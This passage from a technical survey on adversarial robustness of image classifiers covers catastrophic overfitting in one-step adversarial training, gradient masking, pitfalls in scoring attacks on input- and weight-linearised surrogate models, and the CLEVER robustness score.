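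Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, $\lambda$ is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The budget limits each entry of $\delta$, but the bound on the error depends on the L2 norm. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$, so for an input with $d$ entries the L2 norm is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, the largest the budget allows. For a CIFAR-10 image at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, that is about 1.74. If an attacker changes only a quarter of the pixel values, still by 8/255 each, the L∞ norm stays the same, but the L2 norm halves and the bound on the error falls to a quarter.

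Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked this on networks whose activation function has kinks, where the second-order formula does not strictly apply. They took changes with every entry at $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ and set different fractions of the entries to zero, to vary the L2 norm while keeping $\varepsilon$ fixed. The linearisation error, averaged over 512 test images, depended strongly on the L2 norm for both an ordinary and a PGD-trained network. The effect was larger for FGSM changes than for random ones.

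The result also gave Andriushchenko and Flammarion a new explanation for a popular fix, the random start. Wong, Rice and Kolter had found that one-step training at 8/255 often avoids the collapse if each attack starts from a random point in the box, takes a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ and clips the result. They suggested that the random start helps by making the training examples more varied. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD but forced every change to a corner of the box, which removed the extra variety. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety did not seem to matter.

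Their own explanation was that a random start shortens the step. For a step size $\alpha$ of at most $2\varepsilon$, the expected squared length after clipping is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ this is $0.79\,d\varepsilon^2$, which makes a typical change about 0.89 times as long as a full FGSM step. At a budget of 8/255, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 makes changes of almost the same length. It reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for full FGSM steps, when all three training runs were stopped early, before any collapse. Shorter steps don't prevent collapse at larger budgets, however. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD still fell to 0% when training used random starts.

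### Penalising misaligned gradients

An alternative to shortening the step is to try to keep the gradient reliable over the step's whole length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's regulariser, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss, and the penalty is proportional to one minus the gradient alignment. The table shows accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with 10 restarts, without early stopping.

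| Training attack | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The 9.92% for two-step PGD is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points because only some of the runs collapsed. So catastrophic overfitting can also affect multi-step training if the steps are few and the budget is large.

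A penalty on gradients could itself have caused masking, so they also ran AutoAttack. Accuracy with GradAlign fell to 44.54% at the smaller budget and 20.56% at the larger one. These models are therefore less robust than the table suggests, but they have not collapsed. The penalty roughly triples FGSM training time because computing its gradient requires differentiating through another gradient.

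### Local linearity regularisation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, had already proposed penalising the linearisation error directly. Their measure is the largest error anywhere in the box:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g(\delta; x)$$

They first measured $\gamma$ in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps it was of the order of 10, and the final networks had 0.0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps it was of the order of 0.1, and accuracy was about 46%. (Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step training did better at the same budget. They credit their step size and learning-rate schedule, so two steps are not always too few.)

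The measure leads to a bound on the damage that an attack can do. Add the first-order prediction to the change in loss and subtract it again:

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) = \delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x) + \big[\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)\big]$$

The absolute value of the bracket is the linearisation error, which is at most $\gamma$. By the triangle inequality,

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

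for every $\delta$ in the box. The first term is the change that the gradient predicts, and the second limits how far that prediction can be wrong. Local linearity regularisation penalises both. It minimises the average of

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \mu\,|\delta_{\text{LLR}}\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)|$$

where $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ is the change with the largest linearisation error, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights that the trainer chooses. Finding $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ takes a gradient search, just as PGD training does, but Qin and colleagues found that far fewer steps were enough.

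On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, their method used two steps, while ordinary adversarial training used 30. It trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware, and its accuracy under attack was 47.0% instead of 39.7%. At 16/255, its accuracy under attack was no better (6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training), and its clean accuracy was much lower (51.2%, compared with 64.1%).

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate than the regularised one under the weaker of two strong attacks, at 55.26% against 54.95%. Under the stronger attack, which tries each wrong class in turn, its accuracy fell to 49.79%, compared with 52.81% for the regularised network. Qin and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training may leave some gradient masking even when it uses many steps.

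### A straight surface can still be easy to attack

High curvature can hide adversarial examples from a gradient attack, but a model whose loss has no curvature is not necessarily robust. If the loss rises in a straight line from 0.1 at the image to 3 at the edge of the box, one FGSM step finds the worst point. The linearisation error, $\gamma$ in the bound, is zero, and the gradient term accounts for the entire increase in loss.

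Logistic regression shows that aligned gradients do not make a model robust. Its loss gradient is always a multiple of the same weight vector, so its gradient alignment for a given label is exactly 1, yet FGSM fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier almost every time. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues' ordinary Inception network was closer to linear than their adversarially trained one and much easier to fool in one step. GradAlign ignores the size of the gradient, so it cannot provide robustness alone. It keeps FGSM effective during training, and training on the resulting examples provides the robustness.

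Qin and colleagues' measure is more demanding, because cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores. Even a model whose scores are perfectly linear in the input has a large $\gamma$ if those scores change a lot within the box. Using a quadratic approximation of the loss, they derived

$$|\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)}{p_y}}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. If $p_y = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the gradient can predict a change in loss of at most about 0.15. A very small $\gamma$ therefore limits both terms of the bound, as long as the approximation holds. In line with this, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a penalty on $\gamma$ alone and two search steps kept 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack. But a measured $\gamma$ is only as good as the search for the maximum. That search also follows gradients, so it can miss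 a narrow region of high loss.

High curvature does not prove that a model is weak. If the loss curves downwards from an image in every direction, the linearisation error may be large even though the box of allowed perturbations contains no adversarial example. High curvature is a reason to distrust a gradient attack, but finding out whether the model is robust requires a better attack.

### Catastrophic overfitting in 2025 and 2026

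Researchers can now usually prevent catastrophic overfitting on the standard image benchmarks, but they have not agreed on its cause, and the fixes do not always work on other data.

Pan's 2026 results are evidence against the idea that networks bend the loss surface because doing so lowers the training loss. He saved a network's weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of the weights. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed robust. Pan then measured robustness and training loss along straight lines from the averaged weights to the current ones. On the lines recorded after the collapse, robustness fell by 69–77%, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end. He concludes that the weights drift into the collapsed state because the training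 loss does almost nothing to stop them.

This does not refute the older account. The paths start from averaged weights, which may already fit the data better than the unaveraged weights did just before the collapse. Pan also trained towards unconfident targets (label smoothing of 0.4). With ten classes, these keep the loss above roughly 1.4, so even a real improvement would be a small percentage of the loss. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the FGSM loss did fall during the collapse, while the PGD loss grew about tenfold.

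Other papers propose different causes. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few input values, and finds that training with attacks in a different norm can delay it but not rule it out. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the training attack to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that a network learns to respond to. These explanations could be compatible with a bent loss surface, since they mostly concern what the network learns as its gradients become unreliable.

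*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty training methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, multi-step PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack and took 7,027 seconds. The best one-step method, NuAT, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, reached 50.10% in 2,937 seconds. GradAlign reached 47.99% but took 5,612 seconds. ELLE, a newer penalty on local non-linearity, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, so straightening the surface is not yet a reliable fix. Plain FGSM training scored 37.28%, but only because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which normally comes from before the collapse.

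Pan's fix resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than 8 points. Adding the reset to a strong one-step method, which collapsed in half its runs without it, gave 50.45% with no collapse in four runs. Pan notes that so few runs are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights drift there too.

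Results on less familiar data are worse. Teymourian and colleagues tested one-step methods on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, with a budget of 8/255. Two established methods that had worked on other datasets scored about 1.9% under AutoAttack, while their own method, which adjusts the step size to the measured curvature, scored 35.54%. They tried other settings for the earlier methods, but none worked well on PathMNIST without a large loss of performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

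## Scoring an attack on a model that is linear in the input

A curved loss surface can weaken an attack because the gradient at the image is no longer accurate a short distance away. An input-linearised model has the same gradient everywhere, so one step finds its worst point. But if an evaluator optimises an attack on the original network and then counts successes on the linear model, the attack can look weak even when it fools the network every time.

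### The largest possible drop in margin

Start with two classes. Let $m(x)$ be the network's margin at the image and $g$ the gradient of that margin with respect to the input. (With two classes, $g$ points the opposite way to the loss gradient that FGSM follows.) The surrogate's margin at a changed image is

$$\hat m(x+\delta) = m(x) + g\cdot\delta = m(x) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i$$

As in the derivation of FGSM, each pixel contributes its own term, here at least $-\varepsilon|g_i|$, so

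$$\hat m(x+\delta) \ge m(x) - \varepsilon\|g\|_1$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $g$. The change $\delta = -\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$ brings every term to its minimum at once, so it reaches the bound exactly. No attack on the surrogate can do better, however many steps or restarts it uses.

The surrogate therefore keeps the correct label throughout the box exactly when $m(x) > \varepsilon\|g\|_1$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that the distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. The L1 norm appears here because it is the dual of the L∞ norm, while the L2 norm is its own dual. An evaluator can thus compute the surrogate's accuracy under the worst attack by counting the images that satisfy the inequality, without running an attack.

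This accuracy is measured across many linear models, because the expansion is redone at each image. A test set of 10,000 images gives 10,000 linear models, and any of them can be completely flat. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a single linear classifier cannot be constant near its training points and still give different points different outputs. If a defence such as the staircase function makes $g$ zero, the surrogate's margin never changes, so the surrogate is perfectly robust whether or not the network is.

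Goodfellow and colleagues also used the bound for training. For logistic regression, training on the worst change in the box is the same as subtracting $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from the margin before computing the loss, where $w$ is the weight vector. One-step adversarial training finds the worst change exactly for such a model, so the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described cannot occur.

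### Why an attack on the network falls short

The network's own margin has one more term:

$$m(x+\delta) = m(x) + g\cdot\delta + r(\delta)$$

Here $r(\delta)$ is the signed linearisation error of the margin. An attack on the network is chosen to minimise $g\cdot\delta + r(\delta)$, but the surrogate's margin depends on $\delta$ only through $g\cdot\delta$. Scoring the attack on the surrogate therefore omits any reduction in the margin that came from $r$.

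Let $\delta^*$ be the change that gives the network its lowest margin in the box, and let $\delta_1 = -\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$ be the one-step attack. On the network, $\delta^*$ is at least as good as $\delta_1$:

$$g\cdot\delta^* + r(\delta^*) \le g\cdot\delta_1 + r(\delta_1)$$

Moving the terms around gives

$$0 \le g\cdot\delta^* - g\cdot\delta_1 \le r(\delta_1) - r(\delta^*)$$

The middle expression is the amount by which $\delta^*$, the best attack on the network, scores below $\delta_1$ on the surrogate. It cannot be negative, since $\delta_1$ is optimal on the surrogate, and it cannot exceed the advantage that curvature gives $\delta^*$ over $\delta_1$. If the network is linear throughout the box, the right-hand side is zero and the two attacks score the same.

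An attack can lose much of its effect on the surrogate even when most pixels move the right way. Suppose every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$, and pixels that account for a share $q$ of $\|g\|_1$ move in the direction that lowers the surrogate's margin. The margin then drops by $(2q-1)\,\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, which is zero at $q = 0.5$. With $g = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.06, the one-step attack lowers the margin by 0.08, to −0.02. If PGD on the network darkens all three pixels because curvature makes that more effective, $q$ is 0.75 and the margin drops by only 0.04. It stays positive at 0.02, so the evaluator records a failed attack.

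Scoring attacks on the surrogate can reverse their usual ranking. With two classes, FGSM on the network takes the step $\delta_1$, provided the loss gradient has not rounded to zero. FGSM is then optimal on the surrogate, so PGD can at best match it. PGD may appear weaker the more it exploits the network's curvature.

### Several classes and a linearised loss

With more than two classes, the surrogate needs a linear approximation of every logit. Let $m_j$ be the correct class's score minus that of rival $j$, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of this difference. The lowest margin in the box is

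$$\min_{j\neq y}\left[m_j(x) - \varepsilon\|g_j\|_1\right]$$

so the attacker takes one step for each rival and keeps the best. The closest rival in score may not be the easiest to reach. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a runner-up with $m_j = 0.2$ and $\|g_j\|_1 = 1$ still trails by 0.1 after the best attack. Another class with $m_j = 0.5$ and $\|g_j\|_1 = 10$ overtakes the correct class by 0.5. *DeepFool* (2015) solves the corresponding problem for the L2 norm: the smallest change that fools a linear classifier goes straight to the nearest of the boundaries with the other classes.

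The evaluator needs to linearise the logits rather than the loss, because a loss is a single number and doesn't give a predicted class to compare with the correct label. FGSM's predicted gain in loss is still useful for choosing an attack direction, and *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) derives this gain for other norms as well.

Even with two classes, where the cross-entropy at a margin of zero is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, counting any loss above that value as a mistake does not work for a linearised loss. At a margin of 2, the loss is 0.127 and rises at a rate of 0.119 per unit of lost margin. If an attack lowers the linearised margin by 3, to −1, the surrogate misclassifies the input. But the linearised loss is only $0.127 + 3 \times 0.119 \approx 0.48$, so the threshold would count the classification as correct.

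### Two vulnerable models, and no transfer between them

A one-dimensional example can show gradient masking and scoring on the wrong model side by side. Let $u$ be the change to a single pixel, with a budget of 0.5, and let the network's margin be

$$m(u) = 0.3 - 0.8u + 8u^3$$

The image is at $u = 0$, where the slope is −0.8, so the surrogate's margin is $0.3 - 0.8u$.

| Change $u$ | How an attacker gets there | Network's margin | Surrogate's margin |
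|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No attack | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.183 | Small steps along the network's gradient from 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| −0.5 | The same attack from a start below −0.183 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | One full step along the gradient at 0 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Small gradient steps from the image move right and settle near $u = 0.183$, where the slope of the network's margin is zero. The margin there is about 0.20, so the attack fails. This is gradient masking, because the network has adversarial examples at every $u$ below about −0.43. The attack reaches them from a random start to the left of −0.183, where the margin falls towards the left edge. A start drawn uniformly from the box has about a 32% chance of landing there, so ten independent starts would all miss only about 2% of the time.

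The restart gets around the masking and finds that the network is wrong at $u = -0.5$. This attack does not transfer to the surrogate, which has its highest margin in the box at that point. The full step to $u = 0.5$ fools the surrogate but does not transfer to the network, whose margin is highest there.

An evaluator could therefore record 100% robust accuracy on this image by running PGD on the network without restarts, by scoring the successful PGD attack on the surrogate, or by scoring the surrogate's attack on the network. Only the first involves a failed search on the model used to generate the attack. More restarts would not help in the second case, because the attack has already found the network's worst point.

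### A vulnerable network with a robust surrogate

In the cubic example, an evaluator who attacked the surrogate directly would at least discover that it was vulnerable. That does not always happen. Suppose the network's margin is

$$m(u) = 0.3 - 0.2u - 2u^2$$

with the same budget of 0.5. The surrogate's margin is $0.3 - 0.2u$, which never falls below 0.2, so the surrogate is robust in the strict sense that no adversarial example exists in the box. The network's margin at $u = 0.5$ is −0.3. Without the curvature term it would be 0.2, so all of the weakness comes from curvature.

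This network's gradient is not masked. At the image it points in the right direction for an attack, it grows larger with each step, and FGSM succeeds immediately. A stronger attack on the surrogate would not reveal the problem, because the bound $m(x) - \varepsilon\|g\|_1$ is already exact for the surrogate. The proof of robustness is valid for that model but does not apply to the network.

The surrogate can also be vulnerable when the network is robust. If the network's margin is $0.3 - 0.8u + 2u^2$, its lowest value is 0.22, so the network is robust, but the surrogate's margin falls to −0.1. A result about the surrogate becomes a guarantee about the network only if there is a proven bound on the linearisation error. If $|r(\delta)|$ is at most $e$ throughout the box, the network's margin is at least $m(x) - \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - e$.

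### Counting linear regions along an attack

The size of the error depends on how close to linear the network is between an image and its adversarial example. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed how to measure this exactly for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it behaves as one linear function until a unit switches on or off, and then as another.

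Their method, ExactLine, follows a straight line between two inputs and finds every point at which a unit switches on or off. In their small example, the input to one unit rises from −1 to 2 along the line, so the unit becomes active a third of the way along. The input to a second unit falls from 4 to −2, so that unit becomes inactive two thirds of the way along. These two points divide the line into three pieces, and the network is linear on each. In a deeper network, ExactLine repeats the calculation for each layer within every piece that the previous layers created. Because it analyses only a line, it often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

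Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from test images to FGSM examples that the network misclassified, and compared them with lines to randomly changed images at the same distance. The FGSM lines crossed many linear pieces, usually more than the random lines did. If an image and its adversarial example lay in the same linear region, the line between them would have only one piece. The table gives the median ratio of pieces per unit of distance in the FGSM direction to pieces per unit of distance in the random direction. DiffAI is a training method that aims for provable robustness.

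| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| PGD | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 |

A function with many pieces may still curve only slightly, since neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. So Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradient in every piece along the FGSM line, weighting each piece by its length. The average difference was more than 250%. They conclude that the results falsify the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

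The measurements rule out the literal version of the explanation, in which the network is a single linear function between the image and the adversarial example. They also make FGSM's success weaker evidence that the network is linear. But a looser version could still be true. FGSM needs the slope along its step to keep the right sign on average, which can happen even when the gradient changes by a very large amount. In the quadratic example above, the slope along the FGSM step differs from its starting value by an average of 500%, and this change makes the step work better than the linear prediction.

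The 250% figure is the more troubling result for anyone who scores attacks on a model linearised in its input, because it means the surrogate's slope is badly wrong over the distances that matter.

Robust training may reduce the problem. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had a median of 3.37 times as many pieces per unit of distance along FGSM lines as the DiffAI network, and 1.48 times as many as the PGD-trained one. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear, but their PGD-trained MNIST network had slightly more pieces than the ordinary one.

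### CLEVER

One way to allow for a changing gradient is to replace the gradient at the image with the steepest one nearby. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, based their CLEVER score on this idea. If $L_j$ is the largest value of $\|\nabla m_j\|_1$ within a distance $R$ of the image, then $m_j$ can fall by at most $L_j$ per unit of L∞ distance. No change smaller than

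$$\min\left(\frac{m_j(x)}{L_j},\, R\right)$$

can make the network prefer class $j$. The number $L_j$ is called a local Lipschitz constant. For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere and the bound is the exact distance to the boundary.

In the quadratic example, the gradient at the image puts the surrogate's boundary at $0.3/0.2 = 1.5$, far outside the box, while the network's true boundary is at 0.34. The steepest slope in the box is 2.2, so the Lipschitz bound is $0.3/2.2 \approx 0.14$, which is conservative but correct.

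Finding the steepest slope is difficult in a space with thousands of dimensions, so CLEVER estimates it by sampling. For each image and target class, Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points, computed the gradient at every point, and kept the largest norm from each batch. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, an extreme-value distribution with a finite upper endpoint, to the 500 maxima and used the fitted endpoint as the estimate of $L_j$.

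CLEVER was designed to measure robustness without depending on any attack. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the score unchanged, because it divides a margin by a gradient of the same logits. A saturated softmax therefore does not inflate it. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average score for the L2 norm was 0.072, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of 0.195. For the same kind of network with defensive distillation, the figures were 0.130 and 0.285, and the attack still fooled the network on every image.

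A true lower bound can never exceed the size of a successful attack, but CLEVER scores sometimes did. When the target was the least likely class, 4% of images on two ImageNet networks and 25% on a third, Inception v3, had a score larger than the L2 change that Carlini and Wagner's attack had found. These networks had no defence that masked their gradients. Weng and colleagues note that the discrepancies for Inception v3 were fairly small.

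### The staircase objection and the reply

Goodfellow summed up the general problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His staircase makes the estimated $L_j$ zero, so the score rises to its maximum, $R$. CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, but the version with steep ramps meets that condition. Its true Lipschitz constant is enormous, so a correct bound would be close to zero. The score is still $R$ if every sample lands on the flat parts. For a CIFAR-10 image and the sample sizes above, the ramps would have to fill less than about a billionth of each step, so the continuous example is rather extreme. Ordinary rounding needs no such fine tuning because it has actual jumps.

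His other objections were more practical. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so every function they compute is either constant or changes in jumps, and the conditions of the theory never hold exactly. Units inside a network can saturate so much that their gradients round to zero. The user gets no warning when this happens and cannot tell a robust model from a failed estimate.

On the project's code page (*CLEVER*, by huanzhang12), the CLEVER team rejected the criticism as "inappropriate and not applicable to our paper", because CLEVER is a tool for designers with full access to their own network. Such a designer knows about the staircase and can work around it. The team's formal reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), does this by running the staircase forwards as usual but treating it as the identity function when computing gradients, a technique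 taken from Athalye and colleagues.

The test of the correction used 100 ImageNet images and a 121-layer network. For the runner-up class, the average L2 score was 0.142 without any input transformation, 0.102 with each colour channel reduced from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Both transformations mask gradients, but neither raised the score.

This answers the staircase example for an evaluator who knows where the staircase is, but it does so by changing the model. The corrected score uses the slopes of a network without the rounding step, and removing five bits can shift a pixel by up to 31/255, so the two models are not nearly identical. The reply is weaker on silent failures. Weng and colleagues argue that CLEVER avoids saturation because it works with logits, but using logits avoids only saturation in the softmax at the output, and Goodfellow's example was saturation in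 sigmoid units inside the network. They also argue that sampling many random points is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. This is plausible, but it does not help if the gradients are masked everywhere.

The same reply proposed a second version of the score, which keeps the gradient at the image and adds a limit on curvature. With $b$ for the gradient's norm at the image and $a$ for the largest curvature nearby, the bound is the distance at which $m - b\,d - \tfrac{1}{2}a\,d^2$ reaches zero:

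$$d = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2am}}{a}$$

For the quadratic example, $m = 0.3$, $b = 0.2$ and $a = 4$, so the second-order score is 0.34, the exact distance to the boundary. On a real CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher than the original on 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but on only 24% when the target was random. The second-order score also relies on sampling, to estimate the curvature, and a staircase function hides curvature as completely as slope.

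*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still lists CLEVER among the methods for estimating Lipschitz constants. Its accuracy varies a lot even when a network doesn't deliberately mask its gradients. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) compares CLEVER's estimates with exact values on networks small enough for the exact values to be computed. For a network that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, CLEVER's estimate of the Lipschitz constant was 37% too low on average, which makes the robustness score about 59% too high. On synthetic data the estimate was 28% too high, which is a safer error because it makes the robustness score too low.

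*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports much closer agreement between CLEVER and a method that guarantees its bounds, with CLEVER's estimates only about 1% too low on average. But at one point in the training of a 3,000-neuron network, CLEVER estimated the constant at about 127, while its estimates at all other points were below 4. The guaranteed method showed that the outlier was an estimation error.

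## Scoring an attack on a model that is linear in the weights

A tangent model keeps the network's curvature in the input, so it avoids the main error of an input-linearised model. But it becomes inaccurate when the weights move far from the point of expansion. An attack that succeeds against the network can then fail on the tangent model, even if both models are linear in the input.

### Tangent models, the NTK and lazy training

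Suppose a network has one output, whose sign gives the class, and training changes its weights by $\Delta\theta$, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$. The tangent model $f^{\text{lin}}$ adds $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta$ to $f(x;\theta_0)$, the network's output at its initial weights. The centred tangent model keeps only the added term.

An evaluator can get $\Delta\theta$ by inserting the trained network's weights into the formula. The network and the tangent model then share their weights and differ only in the terms that the approximation drops. The evaluator can also train the tangent model from the same starting point, in which case the weights usually differ as well.

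Each gradient descent step on a tangent model moves the weights along some combination of the vectors $\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta_0)$, where the $x_j$ are training images. After training, the centred model is therefore a weighted sum

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\Theta(x,x_j), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a gradient step on one image changes the output on another. The tangent model can learn only weighted sums of this form.

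A network trains in the lazy regime if its weights move so little that the tangent model stays accurate. This can happen in very wide networks, because tiny changes to a huge number of weights add up to a large change in the output. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) explains that lazy training results from particular parametrisations, and that with others, even infinitely wide networks are not lazy and can perform better.

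### The gap between the two input gradients

Expanding the trained network to second order in the weights gives

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f^{\text{lin}}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top \nabla^2_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\,\Delta\theta$$

An attack follows the gradient with respect to the input, so differentiate both sides by $x$:

$$\nabla_x f(x;\theta) - \nabla_x f^{\text{lin}}(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla_x\!\left[\Delta\theta^\top \nabla^2_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\,\Delta\theta\right]$$

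If the weights move twice as far in the same direction, this gap quadruples, while the part of the tangent model's gradient that comes from training only doubles. The gap is negligible for small movements. For large ones, it can exceed the tangent model's gradient at some pixels and have the opposite sign, so FGSM moves those pixels in opposite directions on the two models.

Two models can have similar outputs but very different gradients. If they differ by $0.01\sin(1000x)$, for example, their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes can differ by 10. Similar accuracy on clean images is therefore weak evidence that attacks will transfer.

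### An attack that makes the tangent model more confident

A model with one weight and two inputs is enough to produce a reversal:

$$f(x;w) = (w^2 - 4w)\,x_1 + w\,x_2$$

Suppose training moves $w$ from 1 to 5. The trained network is $5x_1 + 5x_2$. At $w = 1$ the network is $-3x_1 + x_2$ and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $-2x_1 + x_2$. The weight moves by 4, so the centred tangent model is $-8x_1 + 4x_2$ and the full tangent model is $-11x_1 + 5x_2$. The gap formula gives the exact difference between the trained network and the full tangent model, because $f$ is quadratic in $w$. The second derivative is $2x_1$, so the difference is $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 2x_1 \cdot 4^2 = 16x_1$, which matches $5x_1 - (-11x_1)$.

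Suppose the input is $(0.1, 0.5)$, the budget is 0.4, and a positive output is correct. The network's coefficients are both positive, so the best attack on it lowers both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The tangent model has a negative first coefficient, so the best attack on it raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$.

| Model | Coefficients | No attack | Network's attack $(-0.4, -0.4)$ | Tangent model's attack $(0.4, -0.4)$ |
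|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 5, 5 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Tangent model | −11, 5 | 1.4 | 3.8 | −5.0 |
| Centred tangent model | −8, 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | −3.6 |

The network's attack fools the network but raises the tangent model's output from 1.4 to 3.8. An evaluator who counted this attack's successes on the tangent model would conclude that the model resists it very well, although the tangent model's own attack lowers its output to −5.0. That second attack leaves the network's output at exactly 3.0.

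Gradient masking does not affect this, because each model is linear in its inputs, so one step along its own gradient finds the worst-case input.

### What happens when the weights barely move

If training stops at $w = 1.1$, the network's coefficients are −3.19 and 1.1, and the tangent model's are −3.2 and 1.1. The signs agree, so both models have the same best attack, $(0.4, -0.4)$, which lowers both outputs from 0.23 to about −1.49. In this example the signs agree until $w$ reaches 4, where the network's first coefficient becomes positive. The tangent model's outputs are badly wrong well before that, so a poor approximation can still give good attack directions.

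Centring can itself reverse signs, even in the lazy regime. If training moves the weight down to 0.9, the network has coefficients −2.79 and 0.9, and the tangent model has −2.8 and 0.9. The centred model has 0.2 and −0.1, so both signs are reversed. It closely matches the trained network minus the initial network, which has coefficients 0.21 and −0.1, but it is of little use for working out how to attack the trained network.

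The second-order formula assumes a smooth function, and ReLU units have a kink at zero. For a two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer trains, one can find the gap directly. With $m$ hidden units, fixed output weights $a_s$ and trained input weights $w_s$, the network's input gradient is

$$\nabla_x f = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s\,:\,w_s\cdot x > 0} a_s w_s$$

The tangent model's gradient is the same sum, but taken over the units that were active with the initial weights. The two gradients therefore differ only in the terms for units that training has switched on or off for that input.

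### Making attacks from the kernel alone

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested whether attacks transfer from a tangent model to a wide network. For an infinitely wide network trained with squared loss, the average output after training time $t$ has a closed form:

$$f_t(x) = \Theta(x,X)^\top\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\lambda\Theta(X,X)t}\right)Y$$

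Here $X$ and $Y$ are the training images and their labels, and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. As $t$ grows, the exponential term shrinks to zero and the model fits every training label. The kernel attack is FGSM applied to $f_t$. An attacker can compute it from the training data and the architecture, without knowing the trained weights or training a substitute network.

The test networks had two layers of weights, 1,000 or 10,000 hidden ReLU units, and an output layer frozen at random values of $+1$ and $-1$. Their kernel is

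$$\Theta(x,x') = \left(\frac12 - \frac{\varphi}{2\pi}\right)x\cdot x'$$

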